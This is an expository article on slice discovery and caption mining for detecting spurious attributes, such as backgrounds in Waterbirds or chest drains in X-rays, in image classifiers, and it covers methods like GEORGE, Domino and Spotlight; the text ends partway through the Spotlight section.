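# Slice discovery and caption mining for spurious attributes in image datasets

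## Background: image classifiers, embeddings, captions and the Waterbirds dataset

An image classifier can be right about nearly every picture in a test and still get a large share of some recognisable subset wrong. For instance, it may misclassify seabirds in front of a forest because it learned to use the scenery as well as the bird. A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share an attribute, and an error slice is one on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. A slice discovery method takes a trained model and some labelled images and returns candidate error slices, without needing a list of attributes to look for. Many of these methods cluster images. Caption mining instead uses a second model to describe the misclassified images in words, then looks for words that recur. People mostly use both to find spurious attributes, which are properties that correlate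 with the label in the dataset but do not define it, such as a background, a watermark or an object that is often nearby.

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The function is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the weights to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and use the test set only at the end to estimate how well the finished model will do on new images. Slice discovery normally runs on validation images because a large network often classifies every training image correctly, which leaves no errors to study.

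Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the model gives the right class a lower score. Every image has the same weight in the sum, so a kind of image that makes up one per cent of the training set has one per cent of the total weight.

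### Waterbirds

The standard example of the problem is Waterbirds, a dataset designed to cause it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with each bird's species and pixel-by-pixel outline. They sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, waterfowl such as mallards) and landbirds (everything else). They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from another dataset, Places, using ocean or natural lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest scenes for land. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water, 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background.

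Label and background together make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the training set, 4,795 images, and of its smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, lists all the counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
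| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The validation and test sets are deliberately balanced because a skewed test set would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land, too few for a stable estimate. A plain average over the balanced test set would not reflect the makeup of the training data, so Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy for each group and weight the four results by the groups' shares of the training set. The balance also makes slice discovery easier on Waterbirds than it would be in most real projects, because the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, while a randomly drawn set of the same size would contain around 14.

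The usual measure of the damage is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and attribute the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr(\text{prediction} = \text{label} \mid \text{group } g)$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from weights already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, although it had fitted its training images perfectly. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, list 97.3% and 62.6%, taken from *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022). The average stays this high because waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training distribution, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

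Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the model is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report 73.8% for an ordinary model, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped after a single pass through the data, though that model's average accuracy was still 93.8%. A slice discovery method's success on "the Waterbirds model" is therefore success on one of several rather different models.

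### Why training on the average picks up the background

A rule that uses only the background, labelling birds on water as waterbirds and birds on land as landbirds, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. A large network can memorise the other 240.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues propose roughly this explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). A network with more than enough capacity can reach zero training error in many ways, and they argue that training can favour the ways that need the least memorising. If the background is a cleaner signal than the bird, using the background and memorising the exceptions requires less memorising than using the bird and memorising every oddly posed one. They tested the idea on 3,000 simulated data points. For each point, 100 noisy numbers encoded the label and another 100,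 with a hundredth of the variance, encoded a spurious attribute that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Large models had about 55% error on the worst group, against 28.5% for the best small model. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, the large models were no longer worse than the small ones.

Those results come from training that gave the rare groups extra weight. When the objective was the plain average, worst-group error stayed above 48% at every model size. The researchers also assume in their simulation that the spurious signal is the less noisy one, which they concede may not hold for real images.

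Relying on the background is not necessarily a mistake when a classifier is used on data that resemble its training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regularised linear model, that spurious correlations can improve performance on such data. Relying on the background becomes harmful when the mix of images changes, or when performance on the rare group matters in its own right.

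A network that picks up the background can still have learned the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues' model had 73.8% worst-group accuracy, but it scored 93.7% when they showed it the same birds on plain grey. With the same change, a model whose training set had no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background rose from 38.4% to 94%. They interpret this to mean that the network represents both bird and background, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. A low score on a slice therefore does not establish how much the model relies on the attribute, in the strict sense of its output changing when only the attribute changes.

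### CelebA and the blond men

CelebA, the other dataset used in nearly every paper, contains some 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the class, blond or not, and gender the spurious attribute. The 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Their ordinary model scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, blond men; the table in Kim and colleagues lists 94.9% and 47.7%.

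CelebA consists of ordinary photographs rather than composites, and its correlation between gender and hair color takes a different form from the one in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. Because most women and most men are not blond, predicting hair color from gender alone is no more accurate than always answering "not blond". Gender can still sway a classifier in doubtful cases, and for blond men it favors the wrong answer. In this respect CelebA is closer than Waterbirds to what one would expect in real-world data, where a spurious attribute seldom replaces the real one completely.

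### Embeddings, CLIP, captions and mixtures

Before a classifier computes its scores, its earlier layers turn the image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the image. In a ResNet-50, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. Two photographs of gulls over surf tend to get similar embeddings, and a photograph of a bamboo forest tends to get a rather different one, but the individual numbers need not mean anything to a person.

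The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, it is 0. Vector length does not affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, have similarity 1.

An ordinary classifier embeds only images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which embeds images and texts in one space. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. Each training step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of $N$ pairs, then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of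 the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The batch size is 32,768, so each step makes over a billion comparisons.

The resulting model can classify images without further training. To tell gulls from mallards, one embeds the image and the phrases "a photo of a gull" and "a photo of a mallard", then picks the phrase whose embedding is closer to the image's. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million training images. This is useful for slice discovery because one can measure how well "a bird in a bamboo forest" fits each of a thousand misclassified images, even if nobody has labelled which ones show bamboo forests.

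A captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence describing it. *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) uses a small network to convert the CLIP embedding of an image into a short series of vectors of the kind a language model uses for words. The language model (GPT-2, an early one from OpenAI) then continues from these vectors, one word at a time. One of its captions reads "Silhouette of a woman practicing yoga on the beach at sunset." The model included the beach and the sunset without being asked to, and caption mining depends on details like these, which people did not think to label. The captions can also be wrong. One version of the model described a woman eating cake in a picture that a human annotator had described as a girl about to blow out a candle.

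The last tool is the Gaussian mixture model, a way of clustering that allows for doubt. It treats the data as coming from several bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$:

$$p(z)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

A fitting procedure searches for the clouds that best account for the points, then gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud. Suppose an embedding were a single number, low for forests and high for open water, and the fit produced two equally weighted clouds with variance 1, centred on −1 and +1. An image at 0.5 would belong to the water cloud with probability 0.73. The simpler method k-means would assign it to water without giving a probability.

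### Why slices have to be discovered

Worst-group accuracy can be computed on Waterbirds or CelebA only because these datasets label a second attribute in addition to the class. Most image datasets have a class label and little else, with no labels for backgrounds, watermarks or other objects in the image.

Automatic slicing began with tables, where the attributes are already columns. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examines a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 over about 30,000 people, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. A slice here is a conjunction of column values, such as country = Germany and gender = male. The paper's program, Slice Finder, searches these conjunctions, compares the loss on each slice with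 the loss on everyone else, and keeps the slices where the difference is large and statistically significant.

Some slices can look bad by chance. Eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and even a modest table has hundreds or thousands of slices, so Slice Finder corrects for this. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later system for tables, also limits the number of conditions in a slice, partly because long combinations are hard to interpret.

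Chung and colleagues also considered clustering but used it only as a baseline. The members of a cluster can differ in so many columns that nobody can describe the cluster in words. Images have no such columns, so methods for images use clustering again, with the same weakness. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of coherence, the degree to which the images in a slice share one attribute that a person can name.

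This research also grew out of medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets inside a labelled class. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), credits them with defining the term. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays and had a radiologist label the subtypes. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

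An expert who labels subtypes in advance can find only the ones they think of. A radiologist can instead read through the errors, which is how the team noticed that a model for detecting collapsed lungs did badly on patients without a chest drain. They also ran k-means on the network's embeddings of one class and compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. This is recognisably a slice discovery method, and it worked unevenly. On X-rays of bones and joints, images with metal hardware made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, a difference too small to be useful to a reader.

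*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drew on both lines of work and set out slice discovery as a task in its own right for images and other data without columns. Its companion article, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, describes the manual alternative. A standard ImageNet network, used to pick out cars among 50,000 validation images, made 155 errors. One can look through all 155 for a pattern, but this is slow, several of the apparent errors are mislabeled cars, and the dataset has no label for checking a hunch about, say, vintage cars.

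Better record-keeping would only partly help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that slicing by recorded attributes is still standard practice in medicine, but misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, which clinical logs do not contain. The same paper notes that clustering may miss these failures too, because training pushes a network to discard variation that does not matter for the label, so the embedding may contain little information about the property that causes the errors.

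## Correlation, error, shared meaning and reliance told apart

The claim that a bird classifier "has a problem with land backgrounds" could mean any of four things. Backgrounds and labels may be correlated in the dataset. The classifier may make more mistakes on birds over land. The photographs in some cluster may all show land. Or the classifier may use the land to classify the birds. Most people who run a slice discovery method want to know whether the classifier uses the land, but these methods look for errors and shared content.

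### Four definitions

Correlation is a fact about a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers, define it as a difference between how common a label $y$ is among examples with attribute $a$ and how common it is overall:

$$P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$$

This formula doesn't involve a model, and its value differs between datasets. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 23% of all birds. In the balanced test set both figures are 22%, so being on water is not correlated with being a waterbird.

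An error gap is a fact about a model and a dataset together. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares error rates $e$ within one class $y$, with and without the attribute:

$$e(S_{y,a})\gg e(S_{y,\neg a})$$

Someone has to choose how large a difference counts. The comparison also has to cover every image with the attribute, not only those a method returns. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the model's accuracy on such pictures appears to be zero.

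A set of images is coherent if people who look at it can see a shared meaning. Plumb and colleagues require both coherence and an error gap before they call a set of images a blindspot, because a random handful of misclassified images has a 100% error rate but may have nothing in common. Coherence does not imply errors either, since "gulls in flight" is a coherent slice however well the model does on it.

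Reliance is a fact about the model. Take two images that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. The model $f$ relies on the attribute if its outputs differ:

$$f(x_{A=a})\neq f(x_{A=a'})$$

A model's reliance on an attribute comes in degrees. The background might change the score slightly on every image, or a lot but only on blurry ones. A model can also rely on an attribute that is not correlated with the label in the data being examined. For example, a model that learned from the Waterbirds training set to use the background still uses it on the test set, where background and label are unrelated.

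### Domino's statement of the problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues build the error gap and coherence into their formal statement of slice discovery. They assume that the data contain $k$ slices, each matching a concept that an expert in the field would recognise, and write $S^{(j)}=1$ for an image that belongs to slice $j$. A classifier $h$ has degraded performance on that slice if

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1\big]<\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0\big]-\epsilon$$

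Here $\ell$ is a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that counts. They set it to 10 percentage points in their own experiments with trained models. The method does not see the values of $S$. It returns slicing functions $\psi$, each of which marks every image as in or out. It succeeds if, for each true slice $u$, there is some function $v$ with

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1\mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big)>\beta$$

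More than a fraction $\beta$ of the images the function selects must belong to the true slice. A function that selects ten waterbirds on land and misses forty others still meets this condition.

Eyuboglu and colleagues sort slices into three types by the reason for the errors, which neither inequality takes into account. A rare slice is a subclass that makes up little of the training data (1% to 10% of its class in their experiments), such as photographs taken at night. It affects the average loss so little that the model may never learn it. A noisy label slice has more wrong labels than the rest of the data, perhaps because annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. A correlation slice arises when the label $Y$ correlates with another variable $C$, which the model may learn to use. The slice consists of the exceptions, $S=\mathbf 1[C\neq Y]$, which in Waterbirds are both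 waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Eyuboglu and colleagues built datasets with correlations between 0.2 and 0.8; by the same measure, the Waterbirds training set has a correlation of 0.87.

Only the correlation type concerns spurious attributes. A model that does badly on night photographs because its training data contained few of them is not using darkness to predict a class. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures, and seven of their 13 entries are correlation slices, including melanoma detectors that rely on the ink marks dermatologists draw around suspicious lesions. Five are rare slices and one is a noisy label slice, so a method could find nearly half of these failures without finding a spurious attribute.

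The types overlap, though. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so they would also qualify as a rare slice, and scarcity alone might account for some of the errors. The name "correlation slice" also describes how someone built the dataset, which may differ from what the model does. In some of the test settings in *Domino*, a random generator replaces the trained network and produces predictions that are wrong more often on the chosen slice. Such a "model" has a coherent error slice of the correlation type, but it can't rely on anything in the images because it never processes them.

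In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that existing methods typically get their explanations from a separate language-based model, so the explanations are only indirectly connected to how the classifier reached its answer.

### A table of waterbirds

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 waterbirds, in about the proportions of the Waterbirds training set.

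| Background | Images | Correct | Errors | Share of class | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 950 | 931 (98%) | 19 | 95% | 49% |
| Land | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 | 5% | 51% |
| Total | 1,000 | 961 (96.1%) | 39 | 100% | 100% |

Land images make up a twentieth of the class but account for half of its errors. The performance gap, accuracy on the whole class minus accuracy on the images with the attribute, is 36.1 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the class-wide error rate predicts two errors among 50 images and there are 20. Clustering and caption mining would each have a good chance of finding this slice, and a person shown the 20 misclassified images would probably notice the land.

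So the table shows an error gap on a coherent slice. It does not show that background correlates with label, because it includes only waterbirds, and a correlation could be checked only by seeing whether landbirds appear on land more often than waterbirds do. It also does not show that the model relies on the background.

### Small birds and chest drains

Suppose instead that the model ignores the background. It classifies every bird that looks large in the photo correctly and every bird that looks small incorrectly. By chance, 20 of the 50 land birds were photographed from far away, but only 19 of the 950 water birds were. The model then makes 20 errors on land birds and 19 on water birds, as in the table, and pasting any bird onto a different background would not change its predictions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list "subtle discriminative features" as a cause of hidden failures, separate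 from rarity, poor labels and spurious correlations, but Domino's three types do not include it.

Sorting the images by size as well as background would separate the two explanations. If size is responsible, the model will do well on large birds on land and fail as often on small birds on water as on small birds on land. If the background is responsible, it will still fail on large birds on land. But sorting works only for explanations that somebody has thought of and measured. Changing the background of the same photograph, as later intervention tests do, also controls for unmeasured ones, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

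The best-known medical example has this ambiguity. A model did badly at detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in another dataset, CheXpert, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) still presents the drain as a typical shortcut for this diagnosis. But doctors can leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, as *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* notes, so the undrained cases may simply be smaller and harder to see.

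Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, had the data to check. They tested CheXNet, a public model trained on the same X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, on 1,476 X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 without. Annotators had recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether a tube was present. Tubes were about as common in the smallest cases (72%) as in the largest (72%), so size is unlikely to explain a difference between cases with and without tubes. Within each size group, CheXNet separated patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither at AUCs between 0.80 and 0.88. The AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.59 when the researchers compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. Even for the largest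 pneumothoraces, more than 2 cm wide, the AUC in this second comparison was 0.55.

That is strong evidence for reliance, though patients with tubes may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compare two networks on the same X-rays. About half of the first network's diseased training images had the collapsed region outlined, and all of the second's did. The first network's AUC was 0.60 on cases without a tube and 0.77 on cases with one. The second scored 0.83 and 0.89. If the only difference were that cases without a tube are harder, one would not expect the gap to shrink from 0.17 to 0.06 on identical images. However, better networks tend to have smaller gaps everywhere, and the second network also had different training images, so the outlines may not account for all of the change.

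Whole benchmarks can have the same ambiguity. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a statistic for how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on the small groups, which penalises use of the correlation, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels of the worst group:

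$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of worst group}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group}\mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

On Waterbirds, the ordinary model's accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, and $K$ is 1.32. On NICO++, another image benchmark, the standard deviation is nearly as large, at 11.1 points, but $K$ is −0.47, so discouraging use of the correlation does not help the worst group. $K$ is an imperfect measure of reliance, because extra weight would also help a group that was merely rare. Still, the NICO++ result is a good reason not to infer a spurious correlation from unequal accuracy.

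### A test set without exceptions

Conversely, a model can rely on a spurious attribute without making errors. A model that uses only the background will score 100% on 1,000 images of waterbirds that are all on water. With no errors to cluster or caption, a slice discovery method will correctly return nothing.

Small samples can produce this situation by chance. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, a random sample of 20 contains none of them 36% of the time. The formal statement in *Domino* assumes that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, so exceptions are as rare in the images the method searches as in the images the model was trained on.

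Images in which the attribute and the label disagree are needed, and adding more images in which they always agree will not help. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on images in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, always agree, so that any one of them is enough to predict the label perfectly. It then tests the network on images in which the cues disagree. If small objects, triangles and blue objects had three different labels in training, the label that the network gives to a small blue triangle shows which cue it follows.

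### Wrong labels

An error is a disagreement between the model and the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet are mislabeled. The mistakes are concentrated in certain classes. In the class "kit fox", which is a particular species, 92% of the images show young foxes of other species, because "kit" also means a young fox. In another class, almost all of 48 images show domestic ferrets in people's houses, although the label names a different species.

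A model that correctly declined to classify these mislabelled pets as wild ferrets would have a much higher error rate on a coherent slice, "ferrets indoors". A reader who did not know ferrets might well conclude that the model relies on outdoor backgrounds. Someone who does know them can check by relabelling the images and rescoring the same predictions. If the error gap disappears, the original labels caused it.

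If the training labels contain the same mistakes, the model may learn them, and then it has a real fault. Plumb and colleagues use this to plant failures. In one example, a network learns to detect squares from training images in which every picture with both a square and a circle is mislabelled. The network learns to answer "no square" when a circle is present, so it relies on the circle even though the problem started as mislabelling. It therefore helps to check the training and test labels separately.

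### Correlations that the model does not use

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model does not use. In the simplest case, from Bell and colleagues, a model that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour, however closely colour correlates with the label.

Networks also sometimes ignore an attribute they could use. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on simple coloured shapes, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. The predictions matched colour nearly 100% of the time. For two of the three network designs, they matched each of the other cues 33.3% of the time, which is chance with three labels. These two designs did not use shape, even though it had predicted the label perfectly throughout training. The third design, a ResNet, made some use of size and shape. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) similarly found that when colour and shape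 predicted the label equally well, shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than before.

A model's reliance on an attribute therefore depends on more than how well the attribute predicts the label. Bell and colleagues also point to how easily the model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the class itself. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which models preferred a feature with a simple, linear relation to the label over a more predictive one with a complicated relation.

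Ravuru and Srivastava give the most direct count of how many correlated patterns a model relies on, though for text. They looked for surface patterns that correlate with the label in a dataset where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Then they edited the sentences to remove each pattern while keeping their logical relation, and checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten correlated patterns, the language model BERT used nine and its relative RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of its associated label tenfold. The proportion may differ for image classifiers, but the result shows that reliance can't be inferred from the size of a correlation.

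Without editing images, one can compare accuracy on images where the attribute and the label agree with accuracy on images where they disagree. Equal accuracy on enough images suggests that the model does not use the attribute, but does not prove it. The images where they disagree could be easier for another reason, which would hide an effect of the attribute, just as small birds can make an effect appear where there is none.

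### Which attributes count as spurious

So far the background has counted as spurious because Waterbirds was built that way. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but people who train image classifiers seldom use that test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12 of them (4%). More often the papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold in new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is not what a person would use (18%). Many gave more than one of these reasons.

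Formal definitions do not remove the problem. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This cannot be literally true within the training set, because no model would learn to rely on an attribute that had no predictive value there. The definition has to refer to some wider idea of the task, which it does not specify.

Whether flowers in photographs of bees count as spurious depends on the definition. A flower is not part of a bee, so it is spurious if the test is relevance, and Bell and Wang cite a study that classes flowers in ImageNet's insect pictures as spurious on this basis. But bees do visit flowers, and the correlation will hold in most new photographs from gardens. A person trying to identify a blurred insect on a lavender stalk would take the lavender into account. The flower is arguably good evidence for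 an app that names insects in holiday pictures, but it is useless for a camera that counts bees at the entrance of a hive, and a model that relies on it will fail there.

The chest drain differs because its correlation with collapsed lungs could easily hold in new data, since doctors in many hospitals treat the condition with a drain. A test of generalisation alone might therefore miss the problem. The objection to relying on the drain is that it can harm patients who still need a diagnosis, because the model misses their X-rays, while patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated.

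In practice the developer usually decides which correlations count as spurious, often without saying so. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer or user intends, and they point to a proposal that people with different interests, including a model's users, should help choose the conditions for testing it. A slice discovery method has no information about what the classifier is for, so it can at most return "bees without flowers" as a slice. Someone who knows where the camera will be used has to judge whether relying on flowers is a fault.

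## Clustering images by content and by model error

To find candidate slices, an algorithm has to group similar images and take the classifier's errors into account. Clustering that ignores the errors is as likely to group gulls in flight as waterbirds on land, even if the model fails only on the second group. Most methods embed each image, reduce the embedding to fewer dimensions, cluster the results, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them.

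Four algorithms recur in the literature. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, and *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spotlight. Eyuboglu and colleagues developed Domino, and Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot.

| Method | Embedding | Reduced to | Grouping | Where the errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's own | 1 or 2 numbers | Gaussian mixture within each class | Mostly after clustering |
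| Spotlight | Classifier's own | Not reduced | One movable region at a time | In the search |
| Domino | CLIP | 128 numbers | Gaussian mixture over all classes | In the clustering and the ranking |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own | 2 numbers | Gaussian mixture within one class | In the clustering and the ranking |

Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the classifier's own embedding because the classifier's scores depend on the image only through it. If two kinds of image had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the embeddings differ, and a larger gap implies that they are easier to separate. This guarantee is fairly weak, because the embeddings may differ only along the direction that decides the class, and not in any way that a person would recognise as "land".

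Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, argue for using embeddings from a separate model rather than from the classifier being studied. Suppose a network that classifies faces as old or young has memorised the few older women in its training set. Its embeddings of those women may then be very unlike its embeddings of older women in new photographs, which makes the slice hard to find. Like Domino, their method uses CLIP. CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so for medical images Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

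### GEORGE: clusters within each class

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to train better classifiers. It trains one classifier normally, divides each class into clusters, then trains a second classifier to do well on the worst cluster. The clustering stage also works on its own as a slice discovery method.

GEORGE takes the embeddings of one class at a time and usually compresses them to two numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It fits Gaussian mixtures with between 2 and 10 clusters and keeps the fit with the highest average silhouette score. For a single image, this score is

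$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the image's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the image is well inside a tight cluster, and a negative score means that another cluster would suit it better.

Standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, which is a serious problem if the slice of interest makes up 5% of its class. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five pieces. It keeps a piece as a new cluster if the piece is large enough and its images have a higher silhouette score than before the split.

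GEORGE clusters images without using the model's errors, then computes the accuracy of each cluster. This can work well when the attribute is prominent in the embedding. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch. GEORGE had no labels for the patch or for whether a lesion had needed a biopsy, but it put images with and without the patch in different clusters over 99% of the time. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters.

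Finding a low-scoring cluster did not show why its score was low. When Sohoni and colleagues used the true patch labels to retrain the model to do well on both groups, it did no better on the images without a patch. They suspect that these images are simply harder to classify, like the small birds in the earlier example.

On Waterbirds, a cruder representation than UMAP's had the better silhouette score, so GEORGE reduced each embedding to one number, its position relative to the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues concede that clustering on this number amounts to picking the images the network got wrong or nearly wrong. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the training set's waterbirds on land, but these could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. That was enough to improve the second classifier, but a person looking through such a cluster would mostly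 see waterbirds on water.

Choosing an embedding by silhouette score can also lead to the wrong choice. For blond men in CelebA, the best cluster from the classifier's own embedding had a precision of about 14%. With BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, precision rose to 93%, but the clusters had lower silhouette scores, so BiT would not have been chosen. Always using BiT would not have solved the problem, because it gave worse clusters on the other three datasets.

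### Spotlight: a region that moves towards high loss

Because GEORGE divides each class separately, it cannot return a slice that spans several classes. Spotlight searches all the classes together. It places a round region in the embedding space and moves it to where the average loss is highest. An image with embedding $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\;0\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and $\tau$ controls its width. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway out, and 0 from a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ onwards. Spotlight looks for the centre and width that maximise the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$:

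$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the best region would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. D'Eon and colleagues tried minimums from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest regions contained too few images to show a pattern and the largest contained too many kinds of image, so they chose 2% for image models.

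The search begins with a region wide enough to cover the whole dataset. Over 5,000 small adjustments, the algorithm moves the centre and changes the width to raise the objective, while a penalty that it gradually relaxes allows the region to shrink towards the limit. To find another slice, it reduces the loss of each image in proportion to the weight the image has just received, and searches again:

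$$\ell_i' = \Big(1-\frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\Big)\,\ell_i$$

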